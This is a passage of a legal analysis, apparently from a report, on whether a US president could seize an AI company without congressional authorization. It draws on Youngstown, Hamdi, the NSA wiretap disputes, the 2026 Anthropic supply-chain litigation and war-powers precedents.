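On January 15, 2009, five days before Bush left office, Bradbury used the Office of Legal Counsel's *Status of Certain Opinions Issued in the Aftermath of the Terrorist Attacks* (2009) to disavow propositions in nine more opinions. Five of those opinions had denied that Congress could regulate how the president treated captured enemies. Bradbury called that position unsustainable, though he still thought some laws might be unconstitutional if they stopped a president from carrying out essential duties. The emptywheel post *Previously Unreleased OLC Opinions Now Released* (2009) fairly called this only a partial rollback. The public first saw the 2001 memorandum and both disavowals in March 2009.

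Brown v. United States (1814), which Bradbury cited, is more useful to a company's owners than anything he disavowed. Officials had tried to confiscate British-owned timber in Massachusetts during a declared war, and the Supreme Court held that they needed an act of Congress. Congress had passed a law giving the president power over enemy aliens, and Chief Justice Marshall saw in it "a strong implication" that the declaration of war had not already given him that power. The case concerned outright confiscation, not temporary control. Still, if the government needs a statute to take an enemy's timber in wartime, it is hard to see how a president could take an American company without one in peacetime.

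### Citizens in military jails

The government accused Yaser Hamdi, an American citizen, of fighting for the Taliban. The military held him in the United States as an "enemy combatant" without charging him. A 1971 law forbids the government to detain a citizen "except pursuant to an Act of Congress". The government argued that Article II let the president detain Hamdi without authorization from Congress, and that Congress had authorized the detention anyway.

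In *Hamdi v. Rumsfeld* (2004), Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, writing for four justices of the Supreme Court, concluded that Congress's 2001 authorization of force covered the detention of captured fighters, because holding them is a normal part of using force. She therefore declined to consider whether the president had inherent power to detain them. Justice Thomas supplied the fifth vote on the authorization. He suspected the president had that inherent power but agreed that the Court need not decide.

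O'Connor added that "a state of war is not a blank check for the President" and said Hamdi could challenge the government's evidence before a neutral decision-maker. Justices David Souter and Ruth Bader Ginsburg thought his detention was unauthorized but joined her in requiring that hearing. Hamdi never received the hearing because the government sent him to Saudi Arabia that October.

Souter came closest to describing an emergency power when he allowed that a president might be able to detain a dangerous citizen if there was no time for deliberation. But he thought such a power could last no longer than the emergency, and Hamdi had been held for over two years. The owner of a seized company could make the same argument if the government had kept it for months while Congress was in session.

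José Padilla's case was closer to a domestic seizure, because federal agents arrested him at a Chicago airport. Bush declared him an enemy combatant in June 2002 and sent him to a navy jail. In 2003 a federal appeals court in New York held, two to one, that the president had no inherent constitutional power to detain a citizen seized on American soil away from combat, and that Congress had not authorized the detention. The Supreme Court reversed in 2004 because Padilla had sued in the wrong district.

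He sued again in South Carolina. In 2005 the Fourth Circuit, another federal appeals court, upheld his detention under the force authorization. While he was asking the Supreme Court to review that ruling, the government charged him with crimes and moved him to a civilian jail. The justices then declined to hear the case.

In 2007 a Fourth Circuit panel held, two to one, that neither Congress nor the Constitution let the president hold Ali al-Marri, a Qatari student living in Illinois, in military custody. The full court set that ruling aside in 2008. Five of its nine judges thought Congress had authorized the detention if the government's allegations were true, and a different five thought al-Marri deserved a better chance to contest them. The Supreme Court agreed to hear his appeal, but the new Obama administration charged him in a civilian court, and in March 2009 the justices vacated the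 Fourth Circuit's judgment as moot.

Two panels rejected inherent presidential power over people arrested in the United States. Both rulings were later set aside, but on other grounds, so an owner's lawyer could still use their reasoning.

### Hamdan and the limits Congress sets

Salim Hamdan, Osama bin Laden's driver, was a foreigner captured abroad, so the president's claim to control his treatment was stronger. Bush had ordered military commissions to try such prisoners at Guantánamo Bay. In Hamdan v. Rumsfeld (2006), the Supreme Court ruled five to three that these commissions were unlawful because their procedures violated the Geneva Conventions and the military justice code that Congress had enacted. The majority did not read the 2001 force authorization as overriding that code.

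Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for the Court, did not decide whether a president could create military commissions without Congress. He wrote in a footnote citing Jackson's opinion in Youngstown that even a president with this power may not disregard limits Congress has properly placed on it. The government had not argued otherwise. Justice Stephen Breyer pointed out that Bush could ask Congress for the authority he wanted, and within four months Congress had passed a new law on commissions. The Office of Legal Counsel later cited Bush's support for that law as confirmation that Congress has a role in such trials.

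The footnote would help the owners of a seized company only if they could show that Congress had set a limit. Hamdan's lawyers could point to Congress's rules for military trials. The owners would probably have to argue, as the steel companies did, that Congress limits seizure by authorizing it only in certain cases.

### Wiretaps and the phone companies

Of these disputes, the one over the surveillance program is closest to a case about private industry, because the government needed telephone companies to carry out the program. From late 2001, the National Security Agency (NSA) intercepted calls and messages between the United States and other countries when it believed that one party was linked to al Qaeda, without the court orders that the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA) generally requires. The program became public in December 2005.

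The Department of Justice defended the National Security Agency's warrantless surveillance in *Legal Authorities Supporting the Activities of the National Security Agency* (2006). It first argued from inherent power, saying that a commander in chief must be able to find the enemy. It noted that Franklin Roosevelt had approved wiretaps of suspected spies in a 1940 memorandum to his attorney general, Robert Jackson, and that Truman had later approved a similar memorandum by his own attorney general, Tom Clark. Jackson and Clark were both Supreme Court justices by the time of the steel case, and both voted against Truman.

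The lawyers relied more heavily on the force authorization. The Court had held in Hamdi that it covered detention, and they argued that it must also cover listening to the enemy. FISA forbids surveillance "except as authorized by statute", and they argued that the force authorization was such a statute, which would put Bush in Jackson's first category. They added that judges should resolve any doubt about the statutes in the president's favor to avoid a constitutional conflict. If judges could not read the statutes that way, the lawyers maintained, FISA was unconstitutional as applied to this war.

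The statutory argument is weak because Congress had already legislated for wartime. FISA allows surveillance without a court order for fifteen days after a declaration of war. It seems unlikely that Congress removed that limit through a resolution that does not mention surveillance. The department answered that the fifteen days were meant to give Congress time to pass further legislation, and that the force authorization was that legislation. Attorney General Alberto Gonzales had said that some members of Congress thought an amendment to FISA would be "difficult, if not impossible" to get. He later explained that the difficulty was passing one without exposing the program. That is a better reason for avoiding Congress than Truman had, but Bush still lacked a clear statute.

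To defend the wiretapping program, the Justice Department had to distinguish it from Youngstown, and its reasoning would weaken the case for a president who seized a company. Its lawyers described Truman's order as an attempt to control an industry, in a field the Constitution gives mainly to Congress. The wiretaps, they argued, were "directed at the enemy, and not at domestic activity". They also thought Jackson's warning about foreign ventures did not apply, because Congress had authorized this conflict. A president who took over an AI developer during peacetime competition with China could not make either argument.

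Bush did not take over the phone companies either. The government asked for their help in letters saying that the president had authorized the surveillance and that the attorney general had found it lawful. One letter cited the White House counsel's opinion instead of the attorney general's. The government did not seize Qwest, a regional phone company that, according to its former chief executive's lawyer, refused a related request for its customers' call records because the government had no warrant or other legal process.

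The government later compelled companies to help with surveillance under a statute that Congress had passed in August 2007. Yahoo resisted an order under that law until the government threatened it with fines of $250,000 a day. A court upheld the order in 2008. The government relied on Congress even to compel assistance, which takes much less power than running a company.

### The surveillance court's remark

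The best judicial support for inherent power in these years came from the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court of Review, which hears appeals in FISA cases. In a 2002 decision, In re Sealed Case, its three judges noted that other courts had found that the President has inherent authority to search for foreign intelligence without a warrant. They took that authority "for granted" and added that, if so, "FISA could not encroach on the President's constitutional power". A power that Congress cannot limit goes beyond Jackson's second category.

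The judges did not need to address inherent authority to decide the case. The government had applied for a surveillance order under FISA, and the dispute was over how closely prosecutors could work with intelligence agents. The Department of Justice had argued for inherent authority in its brief, but it won because the judges accepted its reading of the statute. The earlier decisions they cited concerned surveillance before FISA existed, when there was no such law for a president to violate. The Department itself conceded in 2006 that the judges "did not provide extensive analysis". Their remark on inherent authority also concerned spying on foreign powers and their agents, which is very different from managing an American business.

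### Winning without a ruling

The government also won by keeping judges from deciding whether the president had the power he claimed. In August 2006 a federal judge in Detroit held the NSA program unlawful. An appeals court dismissed the case the next year because the plaintiffs, who included journalists and lawyers, could not prove that the NSA had listened to them. Hardly anyone could have proved this, because the government kept the names of its targets secret.

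An Islamic charity came closer to winning because officials had accidentally given it a classified document about surveillance, but an appeals court barred it from using the document. A trial judge still ruled for the charity in 2010, using public evidence. The appeals court reversed that ruling in 2012 because Congress had not allowed that kind of claim for damages against the government. Customers had also sued AT&T for helping the NSA, but Congress gave the phone companies immunity in 2008, and a judge dismissed those suits.

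None of these courts held that Bush had the power he claimed. But the program ran for more than five years before the government brought it under FISA court orders in January 2007, so a president can benefit a good deal from a claim that no judge accepts. The owners of a seized AI company could sue more easily because they could readily prove that officials had taken it. But the government might still ask a judge to dismiss their case, arguing that it could not defend the seizure without revealing intelligence about China.

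If the judge did rule, a president without a statute would have little to cite from these years. Five justices let the military hold Hamdi because Congress had authorized force against the people who attacked the country, and the Fourth Circuit upheld Padilla's detention on the same basis. The 2001 authorization does not cover a technology race, and Congress has passed no equivalent for one. The president would have to persuade the court that the office has inherent power to act, which O'Connor and Thomas declined to decide, and that this power extends to a company that had not attacked anyone.

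## What legal authority has the government used against AI companies so far?

In 2026 the federal government threatened, blacklisted and restricted Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, but did not take it over. Officials relied on statutes for most of these actions. The main exception was an order President Trump posted on social media in February, which cited no law.

### The Defense Production Act threat

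American intelligence and defense agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for military customers forbade mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In the fall of 2025 the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, asked for a contract allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept those two.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes a February 24 meeting between Defense Secretary Hegseth and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from government business, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile,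 because Hegseth would be treating the same company as either too dangerous to buy from or too important to do without.

Hegseth's threat to use the act was closer to a seizure, but it relied on a statute that might not have given him what he wanted. The act's main compulsory power is to make companies put defense orders first. Commerce Department rules normally let a supplier reject such an order if the customer will not meet the supplier's regular terms of sale, although the department can direct otherwise. The act also no longer contains the general power to requisition property that Congress included in 1950 and let lapse in 1953. Hegseth did not carry out the threat, so no court had to decide how far the act reaches.

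Most of the act's remaining powers were due to expire on September 30, 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* describes a bill that would extend them for five years. In early September Trump signed the Continuing Appropriations and Extensions Act, a stopgap law that funds the government through December 11, according to GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*.

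The administration kept using the Defense Production Act after its expiry date. On October 8, the Department of Energy's *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery* (2026) announced up to $150 million for refineries under the act. Two weeks later, Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) reported more money for a gas pipeline. Congress had therefore probably extended the act, perhaps only briefly, though the spending announcements do not prove it. If the act lapsed, a president would be more tempted to claim inherent power, but the claim would be no easier to defend. Truman's lawyers, for example, had to explain why Congress had let an earlier seizure power expire.

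### Trump's order to the agencies

Anthropic refused Hegseth's terms on February 26. The next afternoon Trump posted that he was directing every federal agency to "IMMEDIATELY CEASE all use of Anthropic’s technology". The Pentagon and some other agencies would have six months to phase it out. He wrote that the decision about how the military fights belonged to "YOUR COMMANDER-IN-CHIEF". He warned that if Anthropic was not helpful during the phase-out, he would use "the Full Power of the Presidency to make them comply", with civil and criminal consequences.

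In most of this, Trump was telling his own subordinates which software to use. Presidents have constitutional authority over those officials, although procurement laws and the Bill of Rights limit what they can order. But Trump addressed the warning to a private company, and it is the closest he came in the dispute to claiming power over an AI developer without a statute. He did not say what the power was or how he would use it, and he had little need to, because Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

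The government made a much more modest argument in court. Agencies that had dropped Claude said they were "merely engaged in internal IT housekeeping, choosing amongst optional AI models". Judge Rita Lin did not accept this, because one agency after another had announced that it was carrying out Trump's order.

### The supply chain designations

About an hour after Trump's post, Hegseth announced that he was having Anthropic designated a supply chain risk and that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any business with the company. The later formal notices cited two procurement statutes, 10 U.S.C. 3252 and 41 U.S.C. 4713. By September, Anthropic was still the only American company to have been designated a supply chain risk, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*.

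Section 3252 lets the secretary keep a supplier out of sensitive military information systems. Congress defined the risk as one that "an adversary may sabotage" or otherwise subvert such a system. The secretary must first consult procurement officials and find in writing that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. He must also notify Congress. The section doesn't let him forbid military contractors from doing unrelated business with the supplier. It also doesn't apply to other agencies, so Trump's government-wide ban needed a separate legal basis, as Lawfare noted.

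Hegseth had trouble meeting even these conditions. The department's rules called for a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence. Emil Michael, the official negotiating the contract with Anthropic, wrote it instead. He dated it March 2, the first business day after Hegseth announced the result. The record did not show which less intrusive measures anyone had considered.

### Judge Lin's rulings

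Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9 because challenges under section 4713 go directly to the D.C. Circuit. In California, Lin blocked the government's measures on March 26 and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on August 27. She held that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against the company for its public criticism, and had violated due process by denying it notice and a hearing. She also held that the designation violated section 3252 and that Hegseth had no authority to order contractors to boycott the company.

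The government first argued that Anthropic might shut off or alter Claude during a military operation. It later retreated to arguing that the company might supply a sabotaged update. By then, no one disputed that Anthropic could not access a model once the military had installed it. Lin also pointed to an email in which Michael told Amodei, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, that "we are very close here" on a new contract.

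The military already had working copies of Claude, and only a contract kept it from the two forbidden uses. Seizing the company would therefore mainly give the government control of future models.

Anthropic lost one claim that bears directly on inherent power. Citing Youngstown, it argued that neither a statute nor the Constitution let Trump order every agency to stop using its products. Lin ruled for the government because Anthropic had mentioned the relevant procurement statutes and Congress's spending power only in passing. In her view, the company had not shown that Trump clearly exceeded "any background constitutional authority". She also relied on the Supreme Court's rule in Dalton that a president who exceeds a statute does not automatically violate the Constitution.

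Government lawyers could cite this ruling in a seizure case. Lin made Anthropic disprove the president's authority, whereas Justice Black in 1952 looked for a source of authority and ruled against Truman when he found none. But Lin did not hold that Trump had inherent power over the company. The claim concerned what software federal agencies use, and a president plausibly has some constitutional authority over that. Owners who had lost control of their company would have a much stronger claim and would probably argue it fully.

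Another part of the judgment would help those owners. The government objected that a court cannot issue a declaration against the president. Lin replied, citing Youngstown, that she could stop the agencies from carrying out the president's order.

The government appealed the March injunction to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The court paused the case to wait for the D.C. Circuit, and the appeal was still open in October. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal the August judgment too.

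### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

The government did better in Washington, where the case concerned only the designation under section 4713, part of a 2018 law on supply chain security. On April 8 the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation. The judges weighed financial harm to one company against "judicial management of how, and through whom" the department obtains vital AI during "an active military conflict" (the United States was then fighting Iran), according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

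Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche welcomed the order in a post, writing that "military authority and operational control" belong to the commander in chief and the department (quoted in Fox News, *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*). Anthropic did not dispute this claim about who directs military operations. Amodei had said publicly that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions.

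On September 25 the court upheld the designation by two votes to one, with Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissenting. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, found "ample support" for the department's conclusion that continuing to use Claude created a risk the statute covers, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). They held that Hegseth had acted within the statute and the Constitution.

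Anthropic asked the full court on October 13 to rehear the case. In its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The full court had not decided by November 20, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that it would probably agree. Morse based the prediction on three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit had reversed rulings that favored the executive.

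### Choosing a supplier and commanding a company

In the April order, the judges deferred to the department's choice of suppliers. Anthropic had never challenged that choice, and its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) accepts at the outset that the department may choose its contractors and negotiate its own terms. The brief does not cite *Youngstown*, because the company was contesting a statutory designation, not a claim to run its business. A president's lawyer defending a seizure would still quote the order, because it shows judges reluctant to interfere with military AI during a conflict.

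The government's one outside supporter in the D.C. Circuit did not go as far as defending a takeover. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement criticizing Lin's judgment, Thayer (2026) argued that the military must be able to demand more from a supplier whose AI is critical to its missions. He also wrote that a company may "criticize the government and decline its business", whereas a seizure would take away the freedom to decline.

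The government can still do a company great harm as a customer. Anthropic submitted evidence, which the government did not rebut, that the measures Lin blocked would cut its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars. Hegseth's ban on contractors dealing with Anthropic went beyond a customer's choice, because it restricted whom other private companies could do business with. Lin treated the ban as an exercise of power that needed a statute, and found that no statute authorized it.

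### The June export letter and executive order

On June 12 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic the export-control letter that led the company to withdraw its two newest models worldwide. The department regulates exports under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The act treats releasing technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export, so an export order can disrupt a company's business at home. The act also exempts the department's decisions from most of the ordinary law on challenging federal agencies, which Anthropic had used successfully in California. A company that receives such a letter may therefore be less likely to win in court than one facing a supply chain designation, although it can still argue that the government violated the Constitution.

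Trump also issued an executive order on frontier models in June. Executive orders usually open by citing the Constitution and the laws in general terms, as Truman's steel order did, so this wording does not show whether a president is claiming inherent power. No AI developer came under federal management after the June order.

### Why the government relied on statutes

None of these measures included a claim of inherent power to seize an AI company, and Trump's threat to use the "Full Power of the Presidency" was too vague to count as one. The administration has not necessarily given up the claim. In disputes over private business since 1952, the Justice Department has relied on statutes, which can make a president's decision harder to review, but it has not renounced inherent power.

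Trump also turned to a statute, the Defense Production Act, for weapons supply. In a June 11 memorandum to Hegseth, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump invokes defense production act, citing limited capacity, supply chains*, he found that conditions "may pose a direct threat to the national defense or its preparedness programs". Those words come from the part of the Act that lets companies make voluntary agreements with the president's approval.

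The government's conduct in 2026 would matter if a president later claimed the power to seize an AI developer. Justice Frankfurter looked for a long practice of seizures that Congress had accepted, and these disputes added nothing to that practice. Congress has also passed laws on risky suppliers, exports and defense orders, each with its own limits, and the government has used or threatened to use all of them. The company's lawyers could argue that this puts a seizure in the category where Justice Jackson thought presidential power was weakest.

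The president's lawyers could reasonably answer that the supply chain laws deal with companies the government considers too risky to use, and that export controls restrict where technology goes. Neither addresses a developer that a president considers too important to leave in private hands. The Defense Production Act comes closer, but Congress let its requisition power lapse in 1953, which is probably the owners' best evidence that Congress has considered the question.

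## Can a technology race with China trigger presidential war powers?

A president who could find no statute to justify taking over an AI developer might argue that the race with China is a kind of war. The argument would not fail just because Congress had not declared war, since American courts have recognized undeclared wars. But all of those wars involved fighting by armed forces, and the president's lawyers would have to explain how a contest between research laboratories resembles them.

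### Wars that Congress never declared

In the late 1790s, French privateers began seizing American merchant ships because France resented an American treaty with Britain. Congress let the navy fight back at sea but did not declare war. A privateer captured the American ship Eliza in 1799, and Captain Tingy of the navy recaptured it three weeks later. A statute entitled him to half the value of the ship and cargo if he had retaken them from "the enemy". The owner, Bas, argued that France was not an enemy because the two countries were not at war.

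The Supreme Court ruled for the captain in Bas v. Tingy (1800). Justice Bushrod Washington described war as a "contention by force between two nations" under the authority of their governments. He called the conflict an "imperfect" war, in which people may fight only as far as their government has authorized them. Justice Samuel Chase noted that Congress had authorized fighting at sea but not on land. A president could cite the case to show that a war needs no declaration, but the justices also required force and looked to Congress for the limits of the war.

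The Prize Cases (1863) are more useful to a president because Lincoln had acted before Congress did. In April 1861, with Congress out of session, he ordered a blockade of Southern ports, and the navy captured ships that tried to pass. The owners argued that the captures were unlawful without a declared war. The Supreme Court upheld the blockade by five votes to four. Justice Robert Grier wrote that a president cannot start a war, but if one begins, he is "bound to resist force by force" and need not wait "for Congress to baptize it with a name". The dissenters thought the war did not legally exist until Congress acted in July 1861.

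These cases are weak precedents for seizing a company during a technology race, even though the government kept private property in them without prior authority from Congress. War had already begun with the Confederate attack on Fort Sumter. The captures also followed the law of prize, under which a country at war may take enemy property and blockade runners at sea. Grier treated everyone living in rebel territory as an enemy for this purpose, whatever their loyalties, but no version of that rule would make enemies of the owners of a company in California.

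Korea was a much larger undeclared war. In 1953 the highest military court treated it as a "time of war" under military law because of the scale of the fighting. Yet Truman lost the steel case during that war. Even if a president proved that competition with China was legally a war, that would only put the president in the same position as Truman.

### What counts as "hostilities"?

Congress passed the War Powers Resolution in 1973 to limit undeclared wars. A president who sends troops into hostilities, or into situations where "imminent involvement in hostilities is clearly indicated by ...", must report to Congress within 48 hours. The president must normally end the operation within 60 days unless Congress approves it, though troops can have up to 30 more days to withdraw safely. Under a passage quoted by The Cipher Brief, a president may send forces into hostilities without authorization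 from Congress only in a national emergency created by an attack on American territory or troops.

The War Powers Resolution does not define "hostilities". A 1973 House committee report explained that the word could cover a confrontation in which "no shots have been fired", provided there was "a clear and present danger of armed conflict". This is probably the most helpful language for a president acting before any fighting, but it still requires a danger of armed conflict, which is different from the danger of falling behind in AI research. The resolution also states that it gives the president no new authority to use force.

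Presidents have usually tried to read the word "hostilities" in the War Powers Resolution narrowly. According to Executive Functions' *Trump's Interpretation of the War Powers Resolution Is Wrong But Not Crazy*, the Reagan administration appeared to deny that Marines in Lebanon were in hostilities even after hostile fire had killed some of them. In 2011 the Obama administration argued that its bombing of Libya was too limited to count as hostilities.

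The latest example is the war with Iran. On May 1, 2026, Trump wrote to congressional leaders that the hostilities that began on February 28 had "terminated" because there had been no exchange of fire since April 7, according to CBS News' *Trump tells Congress "hostilities" with Iran have "terminated"* (2026). By then the U.S. Navy had been blockading Iranian ports for more than two weeks and had fired on and disabled an Iranian ship, the Touska. One expert whose remarks Brookings summarizes found the government's theories unconvincing, partly because the Prize Cases treated a blockade as an act of war.

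If the government maintains that a naval blockade is not hostilities, it will struggle to persuade a judge that a race to train AI models counts as hostilities. Its lawyers could correctly reply that a word in one statute does not define war under the Constitution, but the OLC has set a high threshold for constitutional war too.

### The OLC's test for using force

When a president wants to use force without Congress, the OLC asks whether the operation serves sufficiently important national interests and whether its expected "nature, scope, and duration" would make it a war in the constitutional sense, which Congress must approve. Just Security quotes the office's view that such a war usually involves "prolonged and substantial military engagements", typically ones that expose American troops to danger.

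In a discussion summarized by Brookings, the law professor Ashley Deeks observed that the list of recognized interests has grown so long that the first question hardly limits a president. Staying ahead of China in AI would surely qualify as such an interest. The second question is flexible too. Pompilio (2026), in *Trump Administration Releases Legal Opinion on Maduro Capture, Attacks on Venezuela*, reports that the OLC did not think the operation that captured Venezuela's president was a war in this sense. Just Security criticizes the OLC's memorandum for setting out arguments and leaving the constitutional judgment to the president.

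The OLC's test, however loosely applied, covers only when a president may use the armed forces. Passing it would not give the president control of a factory at home. The test also becomes harder to pass as a conflict grows, so a president who described the contest with China as a great war would strengthen the case for seeking authorization from Congress.

Even if a president could lawfully order an air strike on a Chinese data center, that would not give him power over a data center in Virginia. Otherwise, a president could take control of an industry by starting a fight abroad, which is what Jackson feared.

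### The argument from foreign affairs

A president might rely instead on the power to conduct foreign relations, which does not depend on a war. The case usually cited for this power is United States v. Curtiss-Wright Export Corp. (1936). In 1934 Congress let Franklin Roosevelt ban arms sales to Bolivia and Paraguay, which were at war with each other, if he found that a ban might help bring peace. He imposed one, and the government prosecuted Curtiss-Wright for conspiring to sell machine guns to Bolivia. The company argued that Congress had given the president too much of its power.

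The Supreme Court disagreed, seven to one. Justice George Sutherland wrote that the president, as the nation's sole organ in international relations, has a "plenary and exclusive power" that does not depend on an act of Congress. Government lawyers have quoted the passage ever since. A lawyer defending the seizure of an AI company would add that AI now shapes the balance of power between countries, so control of the company is a matter of foreign policy.

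Much of Sutherland's opinion was unnecessary to the result because Roosevelt was acting under a statute, as Jackson pointed out in his Youngstown concurrence. Sutherland also distinguished foreign from domestic affairs. He accepted that in "our internal affairs" the federal government has only the powers the Constitution lists and those needed to carry them out. Taking over an American company is an internal act even if its purpose is to compete with China, so Sutherland's distinction counts against the seizure.

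The Supreme Court narrowed Curtiss-Wright in Zivotofsky v. Kerry (2015), a case about passports. Justice Kennedy held that only the president may recognize foreign states, but he declined to endorse a broader exclusive power over foreign relations. He wrote that the executive is "not free from the ordinary controls and checks of Congress" just because a matter concerns foreign affairs. The president still prevailed over a statute, so the decision was not a general defeat for presidential power. But recognizing a foreign government is a diplomatic act that does not take anyone's property.

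President George W. Bush tried to make state courts comply with a judgment of the International Court of Justice. In Medellín v. Texas (2008), the Supreme Court accepted that he had good diplomatic reasons but held that he could not turn the judgment into binding domestic law by himself. Courts would probably also hold that a president's wish to keep ahead of China does not expand presidential power.

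### "Invasion" in the Alien Enemies Act cases

Cases under the Alien Enemies Act of 1798 offer the best recent evidence of how judges respond when a president applies the language of war to other threats. The act lets a president detain and deport citizens of a hostile country during a declared war, or when a foreign nation or government carries out, attempts or threatens an "invasion or predatory incursion" against American territory. On March 14, 2025, Trump proclaimed that the Venezuelan gang Tren de Aragua was doing this at the direction of Venezuela's government.

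The government began deporting Venezuelans under the act the next day and refused to turn its planes around when a judge ordered it to. In April the Supreme Court ruled, five to four, that detainees had to bring their challenges in the district where the government held them. It also said they must receive notice and time to go to court before being deported. When officials seemed ready to deport a group detained in northern Texas without proper notice, the justices blocked them shortly before 1 a.m. on April 19. The justices did not decide whether there had been an invasion.

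In September, a panel of the Fifth Circuit (2025), the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, concluded by two votes to one that the president had probably misused the act. It defined an invasion as an act of war in which a military force, controlled or at least directed by another country, enters the United States with hostile intent. A predatory incursion could be smaller, such as a raid, but it still required "armed forces of some size and cohesion" under a foreign government's direction.

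The judges accepted Trump's factual findings but rejected the labels he put on them. For instance, they accepted that the gang used drugs as a weapon. But an enemy in 1798 could also have tried to sicken Americans, and nobody then would have called that an invasion. The judges acknowledged that war changes and that a country can now use computers "to disrupt or even cripple an enemy", but a modern method would count only if it was comparable to what Congress had in mind in 1798.

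The panel also relied on Sterling v. Constantin (1932), which would help the owners of a seized company. The governor of Texas had declared an insurrection in the East Texas oil fields, where producers were pumping more than state regulators allowed, and used troops to enforce the limits. Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes, who had defended broad wartime powers in 1917, accepted that the governor could decide whether to call out the troops, but not that this decision justified everything the troops then did to private property. The Supreme Court found no military necessity for the production limits and upheld an injunction against them.

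The full Fifth Circuit set aside the panel's ruling and reheard the case. Meanwhile, the government used ordinary immigration law to deport the three men who had sued, so Chief Judge Jennifer Elrod dismissed the appeal as moot in *W.M.M. v. Trump* on August 13, 2026. Vladeck regards the outcome as a practical defeat for Trump, because nobody appears to have been deported under the act since March 15, 2025, but he notes that no binding precedent prevents the government from trying the theory again. A dispute over the first deportations continued in the D.C. Circuit, where judges disagreed that September about an order to help bring the Venezuelans back, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Judges Clash Over Fate Of Deported Venezuelans*.

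Judge James Ho agreed that the Fifth Circuit case was moot but would have ruled for Trump. He argued that judges may not review a president's finding of an invasion, just as they may not question a declaration of war. He quoted Grier's passage from the Prize Cases and an 1827 decision, Martin v. Mott, that made the president's judgment conclusive when calling out the militia. The panel had answered that Mott concerned an immediate need for troops after British forces had physically invaded the country. Unlike the panel, a federal judge in Pennsylvania had accepted in *A.S.R. v. Trump* (2025) that the gang's conduct could be a predatory incursion.

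Even complete deference from the courts would do little to help a president seize an AI company, because the act covers only people from the hostile country. If a court accepted that Chinese hacking was an invasion, the government could detain Chinese citizens who worked for the developer, but it could not use the act to take the developer's computers. A president who claimed inherent power would also have no statute to rely on.

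### From competition to open fighting

If China is only building better models, that does not trigger the president's war powers. The president can still negotiate, direct federal agencies and use the laws on exports and investment. The inherent power to seize a company is at its weakest in that case, and how far the United States is ahead or behind makes no legal difference.

A Cairo Review article lists a Chinese breakthrough among the shocks that could push Washington toward tighter control of AI developers. Such a breakthrough would put political pressure on a president without adding any legal authority. The article also warns that when Washington treats its AI companies as part of a national security project, Beijing has more reason to do the same. A president who called the race a war might therefore make an actual conflict more likely.

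Theft of model weights by Chinese agents would be a crime and possibly a serious loss to national security. The president could prosecute the thieves, expel diplomats, impose sanctions under existing statutes and send investigators to help the company. These strong powers come mostly from laws Congress has passed. A lawyer might call the theft a predatory incursion, since eighteenth-century writers used "predatory" to describe plunder. That argument would probably fail under the Fifth Circuit panel's method, because foreign spies could already copy secret papers in 1798. The president would also need a justification beyond the theft itself to take the company from its owners.

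A damaging cyberattack is the hardest case to classify. If hackers in the Chinese military caused a dam to fail or aircraft to crash, the United States would probably regard it as a use of force. Harold Koh, then the State Department's chief lawyer, said in 2012 that cyber operations causing death, injury or significant destruction would likely qualify. The president would have strong power to repel such an attack, including by ordering the armed forces to strike back. The president would have much less power to respond to an operation that only copied files or took a website offline.

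At home, the president could perhaps order officials to disconnect a private system that was spreading the attack, or to use one briefly if nothing else could stop the attack. That power would depend on the old emergency test for military takings, which requires an immediate need for the particular property. A 2018 law also lets the military respond to a continuing campaign of Chinese cyberattacks by taking proportionate action in "foreign cyberspace", but the company's lawyers would argue that this wording excludes action against systems in the United States.

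If Chinese forces were about to fire on American ships or bases, the president could send troops to defend them without waiting for Congress. The president would also have a stronger claim to use private property at home, and Justice Burton left open what a president could do about a "threatened attack". An officer might lawfully take over computers that soldiers needed within hours. The president's power to take control of the whole company would remain doubtful, partly because Congress has already provided for this situation. Current law lets a president, "in time of war or when war is imminent", take possession of certain plants whose owners refuse military orders. That law was written for factories, and a president who went beyond it because it was too narrow for AI would face much the same objection as Truman did.

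An attack on Taiwan alone would not be an attack on the United States. If the president joined the fighting, the resulting war with China would very likely be prolonged and substantial enough to need approval from Congress under the OLC's own test.

Once American and Chinese forces were fighting, the president's military powers would be at their strongest, and judges would be reluctant to question an urgent taking near the fighting or for troops in combat. If Congress had declared war, the president could also cite Roosevelt's wartime seizures, which Justice Frankfurter set aside as a separate category in the 1952 steel case. But Congress would almost certainly pass new laws on industry in a war of this size, and the legality of a seizure would then depend largely on those laws. Without them, a president who wanted lasting control of an AI developer would still have to show how the seizure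 differed from Truman's seizure of the steel mills during the Korean War.

### Losing before the first shot

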